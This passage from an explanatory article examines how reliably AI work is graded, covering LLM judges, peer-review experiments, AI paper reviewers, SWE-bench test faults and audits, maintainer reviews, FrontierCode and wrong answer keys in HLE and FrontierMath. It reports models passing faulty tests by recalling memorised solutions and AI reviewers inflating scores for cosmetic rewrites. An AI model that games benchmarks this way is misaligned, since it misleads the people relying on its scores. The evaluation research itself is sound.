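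An accuracy of 0.83 means about one verdict in six is wrong, but the judge can't have wrongly awarded marks that often on the weakest submissions. Agents based on o3-mini averaged 2.6% of the available marks from this judge. Even if all those marks were mistakes, its false positive rate on their work, weighted by marks, was at most 2.6%. Much of that work was easy to grade as failing, because a submission without a script to run gets zero on all execution and result criteria. JudgeEval's replications were probably more complete, which left more room for mistakes. As agents improve, more of their work will be this hard to grade, and the judge's errors will matter more.

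### What small criteria help with, and what they miss

Small criteria let the judge look for one thing at a time and give partial credit for partial work. When a grade is disputed, an expert can check only the criterion in question. Random errors also average out, though a general tendency to be lenient or strict would not. PaperBench has about 416 criteria per paper, so if all had equal weight and the judge got a random 17% wrong, those errors would add a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83/416} = 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points, to the score.

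A mistake that affects hundreds of criteria together might also barely lower the score. If an agent accidentally trains its model on the test data, the code can still contain every required part, run without errors and produce results that match the paper. Nearly all the criteria would pass unless one of them covered the separation of training and test data, and even then the judge might miss the mistake if the relevant file was not among its ten files. The scoring also assumes that meeting all the small criteria amounts to replicating the paper, which is true only to the extent that the rubric is complete.

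Code that looks right can earn many marks without reproducing any results. In a cheaper version of PaperBench, the judge grades only the code criteria and nobody runs the code. An agent based on o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

Newer judges are more accurate on single criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,615 criteria for research reports written by AI systems. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% and people scored 94.5%. On 843 criteria for long records of coding agents' work, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%.

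The accuracy figures for people follow almost directly from the labelling method, so they are not an independent measure of human accuracy. Two groups labelled every criterion and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. Whenever the groups disagreed on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matched the final label, so their average raw accuracy had to be about 95%. If both groups made the same mistake and the final label kept it, the mistake counted as a correct answer. Peng and colleagues had also removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were too vague to check, although real rubrics often contain such criteria.

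The mistakes of the three strongest judges overlapped by only 16% on the research reports, so a panel of different models is more promising here than in the medical study where the judges were all lenient in the same way. Repeating the same judge helped up to about three to five votes, but more votes did not remove its consistent mistakes. Putting several criteria in one prompt saves money, but on the coding records accuracy often fell by more than ten points once a prompt had four or five criteria.

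Judges do much worse when they have to find a fault without knowing where it is. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers planted faults in the work of AI research agents, and the best judges scored 45.7% on faults in reasoning, 54.5% on faults in tool use and 47.5% on faults in the final report. Judges can also agree closely and still fail in this way. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same runs of AI scientists, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.91. Yet when the researchers edited the data to remove evidence, the Opus judge's score changed by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than the 0.22 change in the benchmark's original score.

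### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is the usual standard for judging whole papers, but its reliability is low. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed 882 of these papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the kappa is 1 − 0.230/0.351 = 0.34.

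Even this slightly overstates the agreement, because it counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without them, the disagreement rate is 26.6% and the kappa is 0.31. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted, much as in a smaller experiment in 2014. The committees agreed even less about the very best papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

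When two committees disagreed on a paper, the conference later showed their chairs the other committee's reviews. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by their decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Some disagreements had a clear cause, such as an error in a proof that only one committee noticed.

Individual reviewers are less consistent than committees. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions to compare how different reviewers ordered pairs of papers, and found that the reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time. Differences in strictness lowered this figure, because the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers. Still, matching 65% of such orderings would be a good result for a judge, whereas o3's 65% on SciArena is far below what researchers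 achieve.

### Reviews written by models

Peer review is so noisy that a model can match its overall reliability and still be unsuitable as a replacement. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer to assess papers written by their research system, The AI Scientist. They compared the reviewer's decisions with those made at ICLR, another large conference. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for people in the NeurIPS experiment.

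However, people and the automated reviewer tended to make opposite errors. People wrongly accepted 17% of the papers rejected in the reference decisions and wrongly rejected 52% of those accepted. For the automated reviewer, these rates were 52% and 17%. If a conference received 1,000 papers and 250 deserved acceptance, people would accept about 248 at these rates, and the automated reviewer would accept about 598. Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to show that newer models write better papers. That comparison may hold if the reviewer is equally lenient towards every model, but its scores are weaker evidence for their claim that the papers are close to the standard of a conference workshop.

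Acceptance decisions are also weak evidence of whether a review's criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI agents. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2 and 79.1% for the worst human reviewer. But GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, at 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer.

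The comparison has some weaknesses. The AI agents could make only five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and also listed minor points, which lowered their share. The AI criticisms followed a fixed layout with quotations, so the scientists could probably tell them from the human ones. The scientists' comments still show what the agents do well and badly. The agents read the submitted code, which reviewers rarely have time to do, and found real inconsistencies in it. They also complained that material was missing when it was in the paper, and misjudged what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, although CERN experiments normally keep that material internal.

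Different AI reviewers also make the same criticisms more often than different human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. *APRES* (2026) found that model committees reach more consistent decisions than the NeurIPS committees did, and takes this as a sign that they measure quality more reliably. The model committees could also be more consistent because their models detect and miss the same things.

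Kim and colleagues then tried to replace the scientists with a model that grades the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, and the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. However, the scientists' kappa was only 0.28, which, combined with their rate of agreement, implies that they called about 89% of the criticisms correct. A grader that approved every criticism would therefore have agreed with them about 89% of the time, slightly more often than Opus did.

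The resulting benchmark's scores are very different from the scientists'. The table shows the share of each AI reviewer's criticisms that met all three standards.

| AI reviewer | According to scientists | According to the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grows from 10 points to 36. The benchmark covers 78 of the papers and may use newly written reviews, but neither difference seems likely to explain a change that large. The grader apparently favours some reviewers' criticisms more than others, which the raw agreement rates don't show.

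Conference records are becoming a less independent check on model reviewers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, of which a detection program had labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. Human reviewers' average scores favoured an accepted paper over a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from AI-generated reviews. This is weak evidence that people judged the papers more accurately, because the conference used these same reviews to make its decisions. If chairs trusted the human reviews more, human scores would predict the decisions better even if they were no more accurate.

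Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, without adding any scientific substance, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. This experiment doesn't depend on the conference's decisions.

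## Software: tests, maintainers and model reviewers

Unlike a scientific paper, a program can be tested automatically, by running it and comparing its behaviour with what the author intended. Open-source projects also have maintainers, who read each proposed change (a patch) and decide whether to merge it. A language model can review the same patch as a third evaluator. Tests, maintainers and models often disagree, partly because tests check only behaviour, while maintainers also have to keep working with the code afterwards.

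### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model gets a report that the project has already resolved, along with the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass and should still pass after the patch, which shows that it hasn't broken anything they cover. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

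A bad patch can pass tests that check too little. One task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library that solves $x^n = a$ modulo $p$. The function missed the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, as in the bug report's example of $a = 17 \times 17$, $n = 5$, $p = 17$. If that example were the only new test, a patch that added the solution only for $p = 17$ would pass and leave the bug in place for every other $p$. SWE-bench also skips many of a project's existing tests. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* explains that it runs only the test files that the original patch modified, and cites a 2026 study in which 7.2% to 8.4% of accepted patches failed the project's full tests.

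The real tests for `nthroot_mod` have the opposite fault and reject good patches. The original patch fixed three problems and its tests cover all three, but the model is given only one of the reports. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two. Another task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the report. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check its behavior.

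### Patches that passed the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review on 18 tasks from two large projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches for missing functionality and for problems with tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of quality, and judged none fit to merge as it stood.

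Eleven of the 15 patches had also failed the tests, so the conflict is less sharp than that result suggests. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly implement the core functionality. Even if half of all test-passing patches were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. METR estimated that the test-passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, so they were still useful to a developer.

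In a larger follow-up study by METR (2026), four maintainers of the widely used Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all 47.

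METR treats the 68% as a human baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. Before this adjustment, the models' average score was 34.9 points higher by the tests than by the maintainers' verdicts, and afterwards the gap was 24.2 points. If $A$ is the average share of attempts that passed the tests and $M$ is the share that the maintainers accepted, both in percent, then

$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

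which gives $A \approx 58$ and $M \approx 23$. The adjustment raises the maintainers' 23% to 33%.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 41% and 28%. The gap would be 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so there is a substantial gap whatever the exact baseline.

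Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. They accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, which the adjustment turns into 58%. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the share of good patches is

$$\frac{0.39 - 0.10}{0.68 - 0.10} = 0.50$$

In that case, the adjustment favors the models too much. But the design also put them at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback.

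Some of the maintainers' verdicts were a matter of taste. They rejected about a third of the human patches but rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried counting a model's patch as a success if it reached that 80% threshold. The models' scores were still only about half as high as the tests implied, so disagreements over final details can't explain most of the gap.

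The maintainers rejected some test-passing patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. They rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed some automatic tests but had none to run during the review, so they may have been wrong about some of the faults in behaviour.

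The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, and the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so the study can't separate a project's standards from one person's strictness. METR found that scores improved more slowly when measured by maintainers' verdicts than by tests, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

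### Two audits of the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the source of METR's 2026 tasks, was an attempt to remove faulty tests. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and released 500 of them in August 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs the benchmark, at first estimated that 5% to 10% of these tasks were still flawed. Its current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats that estimate but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for instance because a test needs internet access.

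In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, such as the name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention.

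These tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks outside this group may have faults too, so 16% is a minimum, and it is already well above Epoch's estimate. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

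METR had assumed that the tests almost never reject a good patch. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's and OpenAI's findings can also both be right, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, and a test with a hidden requirement still accepts patches that happen to meet it. METR counted every failed patch as one that maintainers would reject, so it may have slightly underestimated how many of the models' patches they would accept.

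The second problem OpenAI found was contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Having seen the solution is especially helpful when a test is faulty, because the test may require something the description leaves out. One task in Django, a web framework, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a parameter with this name might have been added around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score.

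OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In that audit, an automatic filter flagged suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
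| Tasks that engineers audited | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks they found faulty | about 82 | 249 |
| Faulty tasks as a share of the benchmark | at least 16% | 34% |

Model agents also reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken ones, and OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, and it would need about 10 more percentage points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Some of those points may come from incomplete patches that passed weak tests, and others from models that guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

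### Would the maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to grade code as a maintainer would. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has a commercial interest in the field it is measuring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers built 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) largely keeps this method but uses more projects and requires larger changes.

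Each task has a rubric, and some of its criteria are "blockers", problems that would make the maintainer refuse to merge the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The grader combines several kinds of checks:

- It runs tests of the patch's behaviour, as SWE-bench does, and commands that check the build and formatting.
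- It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't be detecting the change.
- It limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model reads the patch and scores qualities such as readability and respect for the project's conventions.

On complex tasks, a language model can also edit the tests or the submitted code so that their names match before the grader runs the tests. A good patch would then not fail just because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`. But a model allowed to edit both could accidentally repair a real fault in the code or weaken a test.

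One task shows how much the blockers depend on a maintainer's judgement. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and sent the rest directly to the same stream. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because the lines would become separated if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints. The objection is reasonable, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and mentioned the problem in a comment.

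A single blocker can reduce the score to zero, so one wrong verdict matters far more here than in PaperBench, where each paper's score combines hundreds of small criteria. Suppose a task has ten blockers and each check wrongly fails a good patch 3% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect patch then passes all ten with probability $0.97^{10} = 0.74$, so about a quarter of perfect patches score zero. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria than before, so each check has to be more accurate to keep this risk the same.

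In the launch results for version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. The gap between the best and worst of eight models grew from 11 points to 28, and Cognition says this separates levels of ability more clearly. That may be true, but stricter grading can also spread scores out if some models are more likely to break a particular maintainer's rules. We can't tell from the spread whether the maintainers would agree with the grades.

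Cognition checks its own tasks extensively. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails, and writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ. A Cognition researcher then reviews the task. For version 2.0, Cognition audited the reference solutions more strictly, and in 80% of tasks the reference now differs from the patch that the project had merged. Maintainers in METR's study also often rejected patches that their projects had merged, so a merged patch is not a perfect standard either.

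The main published figure on the grader's accuracy is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the post they describe the 81% as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks". They base it on an analysis of agents' attempts and give few details of how they decided which verdicts were wrong. The most direct test would be to ask maintainers who did not write the rubrics to review patches without seeing the patches' scores, as METR did for SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues report no such test.

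No outside group appears to have checked the grader either. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info" and takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A company could publish much of that without releasing the tasks.

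### Reading code and running it

Models that judge code have some of the same weaknesses as models that judge other answers. On JudgeBench, which includes programming questions, many judges' verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Peng and colleagues found that their judges assessed coding agents' work better when they checked one requirement at a time.

Judges can also assess the tests themselves. In a 2025 experiment, 20 model configurations scored how well 100 acceptance tests covered what they were supposed to check. Acceptance tests are scripts that describe in structured sentences how a program should behave. GPT-4o Mini came closest to the experts' scores. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was less accurate and cost 78 times as much. More reasoning improved GPT-5's accuracy but made the open-weight models worse. Some configurations failed to return a usable evaluation on the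 first try up to 15% of the time, and retries add to the cost.

A judge that only reads code has to predict what it will do, and two results suggest that running the code helps. In PaperBench, an agent scored much lower once the grading included running its code. In the Ramanujan Challenge, judges accepted inadequate code less often after a pipeline had run it. But both comparisons changed more than whether the code was run, so neither isolates the effect of running it.

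OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows that model reviewers can miss faults even when they have each task's full code, can run the tests, and can investigate why earlier attempts failed. For the kinds of fault that these agents flagged, the engineers' judgements matched in 74% of cases. The largest difference concerned tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agents.

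A likely reason is that an overly strict test produces an error message that an agent can trace to its cause, while a missing test produces no error to trace. OpenAI did not repeat the review with agents that could read the code but not run it, so the audit doesn't show how much running it helped. The engineers may also have been too quick to call a test incomplete, although five of them reviewed each task.

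A judge that can run code still has to read the request. A good patch without `get_annotation` produces an import error, and the judge has to compare the test with the report to see that the test is at fault. Both versions of the `LOG_WARNING()` patch print the same text, so no test of the current output can distinguish them. The clearest advantage of running code is that the judge can try inputs that the supplied tests leave out. In the `nthroot_mod` example, calling the function with $p = 19$ and $a = 19$ would expose the patch that works only for 17, if the judge thinks to try a second number.

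## Errors in expert-written answer keys

A wrong answer in an exam's key, like a faulty software test, fails correct work every time. Current models can easily match a short answer to a key, as the 98.9% agreement on IMO-Bench's short answers showed, but even a judge that matches perfectly will reproduce every error in the key.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, competing for shares of a \$500,000 prize fund. Each question had to be multiple choice or have a short answer that a grader could check, and its writer supplied the answer and an explanation.

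Several leading models of the time tried each question before it reached a human reviewer. A short-answer question went forward only if all of them failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed. Question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

Reviewers then rated and refined the questions, but they did not have to verify an author's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The limit is understandable, since an hour on each question would have taken 13,000 hours of expert time. But it meant that the author was often the only person who had worked through the answer.

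### Why the filter collects wrong keys

Models "fail" a question with a wrong key even when they answer it correctly, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail keeps it along with the hard ones. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190. All 50 questions with wrong keys stay, assuming no model gives the author's wrong answer. As a result, 50 of the remaining 240 questions, or 21%, have a wrong key.

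If $e$ is the share of wrong keys at the start and $a$ is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

$$f = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, $f$ rises to 51%, even though the experts who write the answer keys are as careful as before.

About 19% of attempts passed HLE's filter. If every question with a wrong key passed, a 3% error rate among the attempts would have become about 16% among the questions that reached reviewers. This estimate is rough, because question writers could revise a question and try again, models sometimes share a writer's mistake, and reviewers caught some errors. But it shows that HLE could have ended up with many wrong keys even if its question writers rarely made mistakes.

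### The audit of biology and chemistry

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that an AI agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence on each official answer, and that independent experts also assessed answers. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%, which would be about 93 questions.

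A conflict with a published paper doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since papers contradict each other and a language model can misread them. Phan and colleagues reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the keys. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

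Much of the difference between the 18% and 29% figures could come from the rule for counting a dispute, and the two reviews also covered slightly different subjects. Both figures count disputed keys, some of which may be correct, because a reviewer who disagrees with a specialist's answer may be mistaken. Even by the lowest estimate, roughly one question in seven has a key that a second expert would not accept.

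Both groups responded with new versions of the exam. FutureHouse released a "gold" set of 149 biology and chemistry questions, fewer than half of those it had audited. Phan and colleagues started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

### Correcting the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, tried to repair all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the key. If a question was faulty but fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and a third group chose the final version. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. The other 689, many of them in physics, engineering and the humanities, remained unresolved.

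One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes the next words and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. The target accepts a word with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models give to that word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The key said less than 1, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. A model that gave the textbook answer would have failed, which made the question look difficult. The author may have meant to test practical knowledge, in which case the original answer is defensible and the real fault is that the question didn't say so.

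Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which graders ignore, so the total overstates how many repairs affect scores. The published results allow a better estimate. Correcting the exam raised GPT-5.2's score by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points on the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer. If no other question changed, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04 = 26% of the text-only exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table below, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

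The last column is an estimate based on the 26%. All other figures are percentages of text-only questions answered correctly, averaged over five attempts.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
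| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

Every model scored 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected exam, and the ranking stayed the same except that the correction broke a tie. But some gaps shrank, such as Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, which fell from 5.1 points to 1.8.

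The repaired questions were easier than the unchanged ones for every model. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 43% of them correctly, compared with about 24% of the unchanged ones. The filter would produce this gap because it admitted sound questions only if they were hard, but could admit easy questions if their keys were wrong.

Two other explanations are possible. The unchanged group includes the questions that nobody could settle, and faulty keys among them would lower its scores. Zhai and colleagues also used models to suggest repairs, which may have made some new answers more like what models tend to say. Experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained no more than competing models, but neither fact rules out a bias that favours all models.

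### FrontierMath

Slower reviewing might have prevented most of HLE's errors, given its filter and five-minute limit. Some errors also remained after review in FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity, but when Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample, about one problem in 20 had an error that needed correction.

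That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the problems, Epoch released a second version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems.

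| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems after the update | 295 | 43 | 338 |

According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the second reviewers looked at 35 problems in the early sample and found two with wrong answers, six with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is 6%, so the "one in 20" figure probably counted only the wrong answers. Adding those with missing assumptions gives up to eight problems, or 23%. That is still only about half of the later figure, and with so few problems the margin of error is wide.

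*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that FrontierMath's first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula. The problem's author confirmed the mistake but thought calling the whole problem nonsense went too far, because models could still work out roughly what it meant. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records issues with two of the private Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Five months later, Epoch corrected or removed 19.

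So careful peer review also missed many errors, probably because checking a problem that takes a specialist hours or days is nearly as much work as solving it. The 42% may include corrections to wording that left the answer unchanged, so it isn't a rate of wrong keys. Epoch has since begun auditing other groups' tests too, in a programme called Benchmark Reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

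### Using models to find wrong keys

Strong models make these audits practical because they can work through every problem, so people need to check only the suspicious ones. On easier exams, disagreement between models and the key is already good evidence of an error. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared twelve models' answers with the key on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which leading models score above 90%. They then examined 69 disputed questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the models' shared answer was right on 61.

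A model's disagreement with the answer key is much weaker evidence of an error on a hard exam. In the example with 240 questions, the models used for filtering disagree with the key on every question, so their disagreement doesn't help find the 50 wrong keys. Suppose a newer model correctly answers half of the 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys. It disagrees with the key on 95 + 50 = 145 questions, but the key is wrong on only about a third of them, so an expert still has to check each one.

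A model's stated confidence may help reviewers find faulty questions. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the correction. The model had often been confident and right when the original key marked it wrong. When the fault was in a question's wording, models tended to be more confident after the repair. High confidence in an answer that the key marks wrong is therefore a clue that the key is wrong, while low confidence may mean that the question is badly worded or just difficult.

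Checking only the questions that models dispute introduces its own bias. Suppose an exam's answer key has 100 errors and a model gives the same wrong answer on 10 of them. Reviewers who check only disputed questions can fix the other 90, but the model still gets credit for the 10 shared errors. Corrections found this way can raise that model's score but never lower it. The bias grows if tired reviewers side with the model when they are unsure, because they will also change some correct keys.

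The 63 wrong keys found in MMLU, 1.2% of the questions, are a minimum, because a wrong key that matches the models' answers would not appear among the disputes. Experts could estimate how many such errors remain by checking a random sample of undisputed questions with the same care and without seeing the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues reduced the risk of missing these errors by having experts screen every question, disputed or not.

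### What wrong keys do to high scores

If a share $f$ of the keys is wrong, a model that answers a share $a$ of the sound questions correctly and matches a share $m$ of the wrong keys scores

$$S = (1-f)\,a + f\,m$$

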